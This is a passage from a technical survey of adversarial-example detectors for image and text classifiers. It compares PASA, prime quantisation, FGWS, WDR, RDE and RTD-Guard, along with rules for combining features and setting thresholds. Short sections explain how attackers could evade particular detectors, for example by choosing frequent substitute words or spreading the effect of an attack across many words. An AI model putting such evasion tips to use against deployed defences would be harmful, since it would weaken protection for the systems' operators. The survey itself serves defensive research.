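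$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(u)$, so they divide the whole output among the pixels. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, each pixel's score is its value times its weight.

PASA adds Gaussian noise to get a noisy copy $x'$ and calculates

$$\mathrm{PS} = \|Z(x')-Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{AS} = \|\mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1.$$

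Prediction sensitivity (PS) is the total change in the logits, and attribution sensitivity (AS) is the total change in the pixel scores. The thresholds for both measures come from 5,000 clean images.

#### Why attribution sensitivity can add information

For a network with a single layer of weights $w$ and noise $\eta$, Bhusal and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\mathrm{AS} \approx |F(x')-F(x)|\cdot\frac{\sum_i |w_i\eta_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i\eta_i\right|}.$$

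They conclude that AS is proportional to the change in the output, but this isn't exactly true, because the fraction multiplying that change isn't constant. If it were, AS would give the detector little information beyond PS. When the noise is small, the change in the output is about the slope of the network's final function times $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. This sum cancels the denominator, so AS is about the slope times $\sum_i|w_i\eta_i|$.

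AS adds up absolute values, so changes of opposite sign don't cancel. Suppose noise changes the contributions of four pixels by +3, −2, +1 and −2. The output stays the same because these changes sum to zero, but AS is 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. AS can therefore indicate how strongly the output depends on individual pixels even when one draw of noise happens to leave the output unchanged.

Bhusal and colleagues tested each measure separately. PS did better than AS on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet trained on the same dataset, AS alone did almost as well as both together. The combination helped most on ImageNet, where it was much better than either measure alone.

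#### Choosing the noise and the rule

PASA is described as unsupervised because its thresholds depend only on clean images, but Bhusal and colleagues chose its noise level by trying a series of levels on both clean and attacked images and keeping the one that detected attacks best. A defender also can't tell from clean images alone whether to flag large changes, as on MNIST, or small ones, as on CIFAR-10.

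The description of PASA's decision rule is also inconsistent. In some places PASA flags an image if either measure is abnormal, and in another it flags an image only if both are. If the two measures were independent and each had an FPR of 5%, the combined FPR would be 9.75% under the first rule and 0.25% under the second. The real difference is probably smaller because both measures depend on the same noisy copy, but anyone who rebuilds PASA would still need to measure the combined FPR.

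#### Results by dataset

The table gives the AUROC. The budget is 8/255 for FGSM, PGD and BIM, and 0.15 (about 38/255) for Carlini–Wagner. The average also includes larger budgets, up to 64/255, and a self-tuning version of PGD, for 14 settings in total. The last column gives the best average among four other detectors. One of these, MagNet, trains a network to remove noise from clean images and flags any image the network reproduces badly.

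| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | PASA, average | Best other average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.94 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 (MagNet) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.48 (Hu and colleagues) |
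| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.47 (reduced ML-LOO) |

PASA had the best average everywhere except MNIST, with a very large lead on ImageNet. But the averages favour large perturbations, which PASA detects more easily. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with the threshold set for a 5% FPR, PASA caught only 23% of FGSM, 25% of PGD and 11% of BIM images at 8/255. At the same setting, it caught 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images, and on both ImageNet classifiers it caught 99% of the PGD images.

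PASA performed very differently against BIM and PGD, even though the two attacks are fairly similar. On the ImageNet ResNet, with the same perturbation budget, its AUROC was 0.97 against PGD and 0.37 against BIM, which is worse than guessing. BIM took 10 steps, and PGD took 40 from a random starting point. The longer attack probably pushed images further into the wrong class, where noise has little effect. If so, a feature that depends on how far images are pushed can fail when an attacker takes fewer steps.

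PASA also did badly against a version of PGD limited by $L_2$ distance. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was 0.59, though the other four detectors scored no higher than 0.55. The perturbations had an average length of 0.25, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PGD at 8/255.

The results were much more uniform on network traffic, where the classifier separated normal connections from intrusions. PASA's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 against all five attacks. However, the attacks changed the numbers that describe each connection, and Bhusal and colleagues caution that some of the altered inputs might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

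### Prime quantisation and Gromov–Wasserstein distance

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) also simplifies the image. It compares the simplified image's neighbours among other simplified images with the original's neighbours in the classifier's activation space, without running the classifier on the simplified version. An attack should move the image to a different class in activation space but change its position among the simplified images much less.

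The simplification, called prime quantisation, works on each pixel value between 0 and 1:

1. Multiply the value by $10^k$ and drop the decimals. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.385 becomes 38.
2. Replace the result with the next prime number below or above it. A secret bit for each pixel decides which, so 38 becomes 37 or 41.
3. Divide by $10^k$ again, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.

In each space, the detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among the clean images and a fixed set of cluster centres for the whole dataset. For each of these two sets of points, it compares the distances among the points in the two spaces, compares the distributions of their class labels by the same method, and calculates a standard measure of how much the label shares differ. An SVM uses the resulting six features to classify the image as clean or attacked.

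#### Comparing two different spaces

A distance in activation space has no direct equivalent among pixels, so the detector can't subtract one position from the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance compares only the distances *within* each set. Three points that lie 3, 4 and 5 apart match any other three points with the same spacing, whatever space they are in. In general,

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_\gamma \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(d_Z(i,j) - d_P(k,l)\big)^2\,\gamma_{ik}\,\gamma_{jl},$$

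where $d_Z$ and $d_P$ are the distances in the activation space and the quantised space, and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the share of the total weight that matches point $i$ in one space with point $k$ in the other. The minimum picks the best possible matching.

Suppose each set has two points, 1 apart in one space and 4 apart in the other. The distances differ by 3 for two of the four ordered pairs and by 0 for the other two, which pair each point with itself. GW² is therefore $2 \times 3^2/4 = 4.5$. Finding the best matching exactly becomes impractical for larger sets, so Kaul and colleagues use a faster approximation.

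#### How much the primes change

Kaul and colleagues say the quantised space absorbs small perturbations, but it absorbs very few at $k = 4$, the setting they use for their CIFAR-10 example. A change is certain to disappear only if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest prime, which is at most 0.0018. The smallest possible change to an ordinary pixel is 1/255, about 0.0039. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks exceed the limit.

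This setting barely alters an image. Successive primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart, so quantisation moves a pixel by no more than about 0.0036, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. By raw pixel values, the quantised image therefore has practically the same neighbours as the original. If the experiments used this setting, the detector may succeed mainly because it compares activations with pixels, and ordinary rounding, or no rounding, might work as well. With $k = 2$, quantisation can move a pixel by up to 0.08, or about 20 on the 0–255 scale, and would matter much more.

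#### What the proof assumes

The proof sets a minimum for the GW distance of an attacked image and a maximum for a clean one. If the minimum is higher, a threshold between them separates the two. For the attacked image, Kaul and colleagues divide its nearest neighbours in activation space into an inner and an outer group, with a share $\theta$ of them in the outer group. They prove that, with high probability,

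$$\mathrm{GW}^2 \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(\gamma - D,\ 0)^2.$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the gap between the two groups in distance from the attacked image, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two of that image's neighbours in the quantised space. With half the neighbours in each group, a gap of 5 and a $D$ of 3 give a minimum of $0.5 \times 2^2 = 2$. If the gap is 3 and $D$ is 5, the minimum is 0, which is uninformative.

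The minimum GW distance for adversarial images must exceed the maximum for clean images, not just zero. With $K$ neighbours, that maximum is $4(1-1/K)(U_Z+U_P)^2$, where $U_Z$ and $U_P$ are upper limits on the distance from a clean image to its neighbours in each space. For ten neighbours divided equally, $\gamma - D$ must be more than about 2.7 times $U_Z + U_P$. The proof also covers the opposite case, where clean images have the larger GW distance, and sets the guaranteed difference to zero if neither condition holds.

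The theorem shows that detection works when an attack creates a large enough gap, but not that every successful attack does so. It also relies on assumptions about how strongly the activations respond to small pixel changes. It covers only the nearest neighbours, although half of the detector's features come from the cluster centres. Kaul and colleagues describe the guarantees as local.

#### Results

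On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, detection accuracy was between 95% and 98% on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% on the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues attribute the lower figure to blur distorting both spaces in similar ways. Accuracy was 97.9% on AutoAttack, 97.8% on PGD and 97.0% on Carlini–Wagner, compared with 82.7%, 74.4% and 86.0% for feature squeezing.

The accuracy varies unusually little across attacks that range from faint noise to a visible patch. Using only the nearest neighbours or only the cluster centres gave an accuracy of about 65% to 83%, so the higher accuracy depends on combining them. The theorem can't explain this gain because it doesn't cover the cluster centres.

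### How many extra runs each feature needs

Every feature except prime quantisation requires the classifier to do computation beyond its ordinary run on the image. The table shows how much extra computation each feature needs for one image.

| Feature | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 2 runs on MNIST, 3 on colour images |
| Log-odds test (Roth and colleagues) | More than 2,000 runs |
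| Noise detector for medical images | 8 runs |
| Number of steps to another class | One run and one gradient per step |
| Direction of the gradient | One gradient |
| Masking single pixels | 1,024 runs at 32 by 32 pixels, 50,176 at 224 by 224 |
| PASA | One run on the noisy copy, and IG for both copies |
| Prime quantisation | No runs, but two neighbour searches and several GW distances |

PASA needs many gradient calculations because IG approximates its integral using gradients at many points along the line. With 50 points for each of the two copies, it needs 100 gradients. Masking blocks of 16 by 16 pixels instead of single pixels reduces the number of runs from 50,176 to 196, but makes the attribution scores coarser.

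The time a test takes depends on both the number of runs and whether they can happen at once. A graphics processor can handle many noisy or masked copies together, but each step of a new attack has to wait for the one before. Bhusal and colleagues measured an average of 0.016 seconds per image for PASA, 0.009 for feature squeezing and 0.005 for Hu and colleagues' noise test.

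## Features for detecting altered text

An attacker has to alter text by replacing, inserting or deleting whole characters or words, so a reader can see each change. The usual limit is that the altered text should keep its meaning and read naturally, rather than a perturbation budget, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, compares numerical representations of the original and the rewrite. It accepts only rewrites with a cosine similarity above 0.5, according to *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

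Character-level attacks, such as DeepWordBug, introduce typos like "moive" for "movie", and a spelling checker can catch many of them. Most detectors therefore focus on attacks that replace whole words. A typical word-replacement attack ranks the words by how much the classifier relies on them, then tries synonyms for the top-ranked words until the label changes. The substitutes are often rare words, and the wrong label often depends on just a few of them.

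### Frequency-guided word substitution

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured how rare the replacement words are. They attacked RoBERTa, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using the long reviews in the IMDb dataset. The attack PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary, typically replaced words that occurred about 1,000 times in the training data with words that occurred about 80 times. When they swapped in synonyms at random, the typical count fell from about 2,000 to 30. Swapping synonyms therefore introduces rarer words whether or not the swap fools the classifier.

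Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), reverses the swap:

1. Select every word whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each one, list its dictionary synonyms and the words with the most similar numerical representations.
3. Swap in the most frequent candidate, if it is more common than the word in the text.
4. Run the classifier on the original text $X$ and the rewritten text $X'$, and compute

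$$s(X) = f_y(X) - f_y(X'),$$

where $y$ is the class predicted for $X$ and $f_y$ is its probability. A large fall in confidence suggests an attack.

In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then classified the text as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, which reduced the probability of "negative" to 0.1%, so the score was 0.562.

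In these 2020 tests, FGWS detected 76% of PWWS examples on IMDb, at an FPR of 9%. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, it detected 66%, at an FPR of 11%. Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ using texts altered by a simpler attack, so the method involves some training on attacks.

FGWS does much worse when the substitutes aren't rare. The attack BAE uses BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, to find substitutes that fit the context. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGWS detected only about half of the BAE examples on IMDb and 44% of those on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics.

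Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the PWWS test on AG News and measured 87% to 90% accuracy across four classifiers. Against TextFooler on IMDb, accuracy ranged from 72% to 88%. They left FGWS out of their tests on typos because it struggles to find synonyms for misspelt words.

### Word-level logit variation

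Mosca and colleagues' own feature ignores how common a word is and measures how much the label depends on it. They call it the word-level differential reaction (WDR). For each word $x_i$, they replace it with a marker for an unknown word, run the classifier again and compute

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f_{y^*}(x\setminus x_i) - \max_{y\neq y^*} f_y(x\setminus x_i).$$

Here $f_y$ is the logit of class $y$, $x\setminus x_i$ is the text with the word $x_i$ hidden, and $y^*$ is the class predicted for the full text. The WDR is positive if the text keeps its label without the word and negative if the label changes.

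In a hypothetical example, replacing "awful" with "frightful" in the review "Dull, lazy, awful film" makes the classifier label it positive. The table uses made-up logits, with the negative class first.

| Hidden word | Clean logits | Clean WDR | Attacked logits | Attacked WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2.0, −1.8 | 3.8 | −1.6, 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Lazy | 2.3, −2.1 | 4.4 | −1.4, 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Awful / frightful | 1.2, −1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2, −1.0 | −2.2 |
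| Film | 3.3, −3.1 | 6.4 | −0.6, 0.8 | 1.4 |

Hiding "frightful" leaves the same text as hiding "awful", so the logits in the third row are equal. The classifier labels this text negative because "dull" and "lazy" remain. If the whole review were "Awful film", hiding "awful" might change the label of the clean version too, which would make its WDR negative without any attack.

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector, an XGBoost model, on the sorted WDR scores of clean and attacked texts. They found that the first three scores in the sorted list influenced its decisions most. This fits their observation that changing two or three words is usually enough to fool the classifier.

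In 2022, they trained the detector on PWWS examples from IMDb, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as the target classifier. It caught 95% of attacked reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean ones. Without retraining, it caught 96% of BAE examples on IMDb and 95% on AG News, but the F1 scores, which average over clean and attacked texts, imply false positive rates of roughly 20% and 33%. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it caught 85% of PWWS examples and probably flagged more than a third of the clean reviews.

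#### Later variations

Zhang and colleagues found that WDR also detects attacks that use typos, which Mosca and colleagues had not tested. Its accuracy was 91% against DeepWordBug on AG News with BERT as the target. It was less reliable on other classifiers, with an accuracy of 80% against PWWS on IMDb when the target was ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

Their own method, MLMD, hides each word and has a language model fill the gap in three ways. Its score is the share of these rewrites that change the classifier's label. MLMD was 95% accurate in the ALBERT test, but with BERT on IMDb it had practically the same accuracy as WDR at detecting PWWS and TextFooler attacks. Filling the gap, rather than marking it as an unknown word, may help because the marker is itself an unusual input that can disturb the prediction on a clean text.

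The method requires a lot of computation. For a typical IMDb review of 161 words, it runs the language model 161 times and the classifier 483 times. A faster version uses gradients to select the 30% of words that the label depends on most, which reduces these counts to 49 and 147. Its F1 score was rarely more than half a percentage point below that of the full method.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measured the change in the classifier's last layer instead of in its logits. They hid up to 20 words, one at a time, and recorded the cosine distance between the text's representations before and after. The average distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones.

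The gap was almost as large when they chose the words at random (an average ratio of 1.88) as when they used gradients (1.93). Attacked texts therefore seem unstable throughout, not only at the altered words, which complicates the explanation behind WDR. Choosing words by gradient still improved detection, in one case from 61% to 76%. But the detector also received the gradient scores as a feature, so some of the improvement may have come from those scores rather than from hiding better-chosen words.

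### Density of text representations

Yoo and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian distribution to the clean texts of each class in activation space and flagged texts in low-density regions. The density depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is a problem because many of BERT's 768 activations are redundant, so clean texts have a variance of only about $10^{-12}$ in some directions. A meaningless shift of 0.001 in such a direction would add $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or a million, to the squared distance.

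Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), handles this in two steps. It first keeps the 100 leading components of a form of principal component analysis that allows curved directions, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the last components for images. It then estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the training texts, so that a few outliers can't stretch the distribution.

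Both steps need only clean texts, and together they greatly increased the detection rate. With BERT as the target and a false positive rate of 10%, a plain bell-shaped distribution detected 76% of PWWS examples on IMDb, while RDE detected 88%. On SST-2, the detection rate for TextFooler rose from 33% to 66%.

When *RTD-Guard* repeated these tests in 2026, RDE's results on IMDb hardly changed, but its detection rate for BAE on AG News was 90%, compared with 97% in 2022.

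#### Space exploration features

Mahdavi, Keivandarian and Carvalho (2023), in *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification*, proposed retraining BERT so that clean texts of different classes lie further apart. An attacked text that has left its own class should then be more likely to land in the empty space between classes, where its kernel density is low. They call the resulting activations space exploration features. Training adds a second loss to the usual one:

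$$L_2 = -\min_{i<j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation vector of class $i$. Lowering this loss pushes the two closest classes apart. If three class means are 3, 5 and 6 apart, the loss is −9, and only moving the closest pair further apart will lower it.

The network can lower the loss without separating the classes any better. Suppose two class means are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every activation by 10 puts the means 40 apart and lowers the loss from −16 to −1,600, but the standard deviations also grow to 10, so the classes overlap as much as before. The usual classification loss may limit this, but Mahdavi and colleagues include no term that keeps each class compact.

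They describe their work as a position paper and report no detection rates. They planned to test the idea with FGSM on two malware datasets. FGSM makes small numerical changes, so even a good result would be weak evidence that the idea works for detecting swapped words.

### The features on the same attacked texts

Yoo and colleagues published their attacked texts as a benchmark, so the features can be compared directly. *RTD-Guard* added a detector that looks for out-of-place words and measures how much the label depends on them. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. The detector hides the five words that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, runs the classifier again and squares the change in the predicted class's probability. It needs no attacked texts for training.

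The table shows the percentage of attacked texts detected at an FPR of 10%, with BERT as the target. TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on meaning and grammar. The IMDb figures come from *RTD-Guard* and the SST-2 figures from Yoo and colleagues.

| Dataset and detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, FGWS | 84.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
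| IMDb, WDR | 97.6 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| IMDb, RDE | 96.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| IMDb, RTD-Guard | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| SST-2, FGWS | 60.8 | 79.9 | 34.7 | – |
| SST-2, RDE | 66.1 | 54.3 | 48.0 | – |

RTD-Guard was also the fastest of the four. It took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news stories, compared with 64 for RDE, 78 for FGWS and 384 for WDR, which needs one run of the classifier per word. But its developers tested it on only three of the benchmark's four datasets and left out SST-2, the hardest one. The median SST-2 text has 16 words, so hiding five of them would remove nearly a third of the text and could easily change the prediction for a clean sentence.

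The target classifiers are also old. Even the tests from 2025 and 2026 used BERT and similar models released by 2021, or older kinds of neural network.

### Attacks that leave little trace

An attacker can defeat FGWS by using only substitutes more frequent than $\delta$. FGWS never replaces these words, so they contribute nothing to the score. But when Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes about as frequent as the original words, the attacks had fewer candidates and succeeded much less often. They left open how well FGWS would detect the attacks that still worked.

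The other features can still detect some common substitutes. In an example from Mosca and colleagues, an attack changed a review's label from negative to positive by replacing "the worst trash" with "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" with "a silly joke". "Tough" is a common word, but hiding it made the label negative again, with a WDR of −3.64.

WDR is more likely to miss an attack that spreads its effect over many words. Suppose five swaps each move the margin by 2 towards the wrong class, which ends up ahead by 3. Hiding any one swapped word still leaves the wrong class ahead by 1, so no WDR is negative. Hiding two together would restore the original label, so a detector that hides several words at once is more likely to catch the attack. Most attacks don't build up such a lead because they stop when the label changes. Continuing would also take more swaps, which a reader might notice.

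Tuck and Verma's detector was also least accurate on substitute words chosen to fit their context. Its accuracy was 76% to 87% against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose substitutes, and 90% to 97% against DeepWordBug's typos. When they trained it on DeepWordBug and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score was 0.649, slightly below what flagging every text would score if half the texts had been attacked.

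## Combining features and setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors compute several numbers for each input, such as one LID estimate per layer or the 51 image statistics in FeatureLens. A decision rule combines these numbers into one score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold chosen by the defender. Even with good features, a detector can perform poorly if the rule or threshold is badly chosen.

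### Decision rules

Logistic regression, which LID and Mahalanobis detectors use to combine layers, multiplies each feature $s_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_0-\sum_i \beta_i s_i\right)}.$$

Training on clean and attacked inputs sets the weights. With 12 features there are only 13 numbers to learn, so the rule needs relatively little data. But a higher value of a given feature can only raise the rule's score or only lower it, so the rule misses evidence from a feature that attacks raise on some images and lower on others.

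A support vector machine with a kernel can draw a curved boundary and so flag inputs at both extremes of a feature. It compares inputs by distance, so the defender has to put the features on a common scale first. Boosted trees need no rescaling, because each tree only tests whether a feature lies above or below some value. Both methods are more flexible than logistic regression, so they can more easily overfit a small training set.

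Any rule trained on attacks can also overfit to the kind of attack in its training data. Suppose FGSM raises feature A strongly and feature B slightly, and logistic regression learns weights of 3 and 1. A new attack lowers A by 1 standard deviation and raises B by 2. The weighted sum is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so the input scores as cleaner than the average clean input, although B alone would have raised an alarm. Training on more FGSM examples wouldn't help, because the weights are already right for FGSM.

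Even a small rule can lose accuracy on new attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used rules with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Their accuracy was at least 97.8% on attacks seen in training but fell as low as 86% on attacks left out of training.

A defender can also fix the formula in advance and use clean data only to set its scales. RLT, for example, converts its two scores into positions among clean images, then squares and adds them. Such a rule has no weights that could overfit an attack, but it can't adjust when one score is much more reliable than the other.

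### When a second feature helps

Suppose two features each catch 80 of 100 attacks, and the detector raises an alarm if either feature is abnormal. The detector catches all 100 attacks if the features have no misses in common, but only 80 if they miss the same 20.

Combining features also adds up their false alarms. If two features each wrongly flag 5 of 100 clean inputs, and they flag different ones, the detector wrongly flags 10. Getting back to 5 means raising both thresholds, so the detector misses more attacks. A second feature that misses the same attacks as the first can therefore make the detector worse.

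Adding the scores can catch attacks that neither feature catches alone. If an attack shifts both features by 1.5 standard deviations, and the features have a correlation of $\rho$ on clean inputs, their sum shifts by

$$\frac{1.5 + 1.5}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}$$

of its own standard deviations. With uncorrelated features this is 2.12, and for bell-shaped scores the TPR at a 5% FPR rises from 44% to 68%. With a correlation of 0.5 it rises only to about 53%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't rise at all.

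Whether a second feature helps also depends on the attack. In the paired tests by Yun and colleagues, LT added about 10% of Carlini–Wagner images to those that amplification had detected, but only 0.01% of FGSM images.

Features with a common origin tend to produce the same errors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, describes a system that uses boosted trees to combine five scores from three detectors. The least diverse pair of scores came from two saved versions of the same network. Using networks of different designs produced independent errors.

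### ENAD

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, combined LID, the Mahalanobis distance and a one-class support vector machine in a detector called ENAD. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around clean data instead of a border between two groups. If $h$ is the list of an image's rescaled activations at one layer, its score is

$$O(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\gamma\|h-v_j\|^2\right) - \rho,$$

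where the $v_j$ are clean training images that the SVM keeps as reference points, the $\alpha_j$ are their weights, $\gamma$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance, and $\rho$ here is a constant offset. An image far from all the reference points gets a low score.

The rescaling, called whitening, gives clean activations the same variance in every direction. Against Carlini–Wagner examples on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the SVM's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.902. Although the SVM is one-class, it depended on attacks because Craighero and colleagues used attacked images to choose $\gamma$ and the share of clean images allowed to fall outside the boundary.

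ENAD computes all three scores at several layers and combines them with logistic regression. For DenseNet, this gives 12 features from four layers. As in the tests by Wójcik and colleagues, the clean training data included images with random noise.

The three detectors missed different attacks. When Carlini–Wagner targeted a ResNet trained on SVHN, LID and the one-class SVM each caught examples that the other missed, 4,168 for one detector and 7,680 for the other. The SVM and the Mahalanobis detector agreed more closely, probably because whitening rescales activations in much the same way as the Mahalanobis distance.

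The table compares ENAD's AUROC with that of the best single detector, named in brackets. Each detector was trained and tested on the same attack.

| Classifier and dataset | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 (Mahalanobis) → 1.000 | 0.852 (LID) → 0.894 | 0.902 (SVM) → 0.915 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 (SVM) → 0.995 | 0.793 (SVM) → 0.831 | 0.890 (SVM) → 0.922 |
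| DenseNet, SVHN | 0.993 (Mahalanobis) → 0.996 | 0.950 (SVM) → 0.960 | 0.985 (SVM) → 0.992 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 (Mahalanobis) → 0.998 | 0.916 (Mahalanobis) → 0.929 | 0.959 (Mahalanobis) → 0.965 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.969 (Mahalanobis) → 0.993 | 0.852 (Mahalanobis) → 0.863 | 0.917 (Mahalanobis) → 0.941 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.981 (SVM) → 0.986 | 0.957 (Mahalanobis) → 0.962 | 0.933 (SVM) → 0.946 |

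Against FGSM, the best single detector always had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so ENAD could improve on it only slightly. Across all 24 combinations, including those with FGSM, ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22, counting one tie. Its average gain over the best single detector was 0.020 for DeepFool, 0.016 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.006 for BIM.

The largest gain, against DeepFool on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, would raise the TPR at a 5% FPR from about 43% to 55% if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. A defender who can't tell in advance which single detector will be best has more to gain from combining them. For example, against Carlini–Wagner on ResNet and CIFAR-100, LID alone reached 0.785, compared with ENAD's 0.941.

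#### Fitting on FGSM alone

Most of this advantage disappeared when Craighero and colleagues fitted every detector on FGSM and tested it on the other three attacks. ENAD was best in 7 of the 18 combinations and the one-class SVM in 9. ENAD's AUROC averaged 0.871, compared with 0.882 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.903 for the SVM.

The worst result was against BIM on DenseNet and CIFAR-100, where ENAD scored only 0.603 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.981. LID scored 0.315, well below chance, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The logistic regression had probably learned from FGSM to weight LID heavily, as in the example with weights 3 and 1.

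Craighero and colleagues describe ENAD and the one-class SVM as robust to unknown attacks, because one or the other was best in almost every test. But a defender has to choose between them before the attack comes, and on these averages the SVM alone is better. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that good weights may be impossible to find for an unknown attack, and suggest trying averaging or voting instead.

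### Choosing which features to keep

Dropping weak features makes a detector faster and less likely to overfit. To decide which features to drop, developers can compare their weights in a logistic regression, provided the features are on the same scale. They can also shuffle one feature's values among the test inputs and measure how much accuracy falls.

Both methods can mislead when features overlap. If two features are nearly identical, shuffling either one may barely affect accuracy, because the other still carries the information. A developer who drops both because each seems unimportant loses that information.

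Importance also depends on the attack. Yun and colleagues removed each part of the LT score in turn and measured the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Version of LT | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Without entropy | 0.975 | 0.594 | 0.898 | 0.571 | 0.972 |
| Without the change in hidden layers | 0.946 | 0.655 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
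| Without the change in prediction | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.959 |

A developer who tested only FGSM would conclude that the entropy doesn't help and that the change in prediction makes detection worse, but dropping the entropy would make LT nearly useless against PGD and AutoAttack. Testing only Carlini–Wagner would lead the developer to drop the change in hidden layers, which would make AutoAttack undetectable.

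The most useful layer also varies with the attack and the dataset. In ENAD's tests on DenseNet, the middle layers gave the best scores against FGSM on all three datasets, while the last layer was best against BIM. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the best layer depended on the dataset.

#### Selecting 256 features out of 32,768

Selection matters most when there are thousands of candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set, here 64 out of 32,768. SAEgis gives feature $i$ a score on each image $x$:

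$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log(1+n_i(x)),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the feature's activation at image patch $t$ and $n_i$ is the number of patches where it is active. A feature that peaks at 2 and is active in 50 patches scores 7.9, about the same as one that peaks at 6 in only 3 patches (8.3). SAEgis subtracts each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference. An image is suspicious if too many of these are active per patch.

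This ranking ignores how much a feature varies among clean images. A feature with a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one with a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, although the second separates the groups far better. Using many features may compensate for some poor choices. The developers found that detection was unstable with fewer than 128 features.

The developers also selected features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them against two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Detection fell sharply when the features came from the layer that passes the image to the language model. After seeing this, the developers switched to features from the first vision layer, and detection stayed strong. A defender with only SSA-CWA examples would not have seen the drop that prompted the switch.

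### Setting the threshold

ENAD flags an image when the output of its logistic regression exceeds 0.5. That output depends on the share of adversarial examples in the training data, which was one third. If only 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial in use, the odds of an attack are about 500 times lower than in training, and an output of 0.9 corresponds to about a 2% probability that the input is adversarial. It is safer to set the threshold from the scores of clean inputs.

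Yun and colleagues use a rule that works for any score. To get an FPR of at most $\alpha$, collect $n$ clean scores, sort them from lowest to highest and take the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

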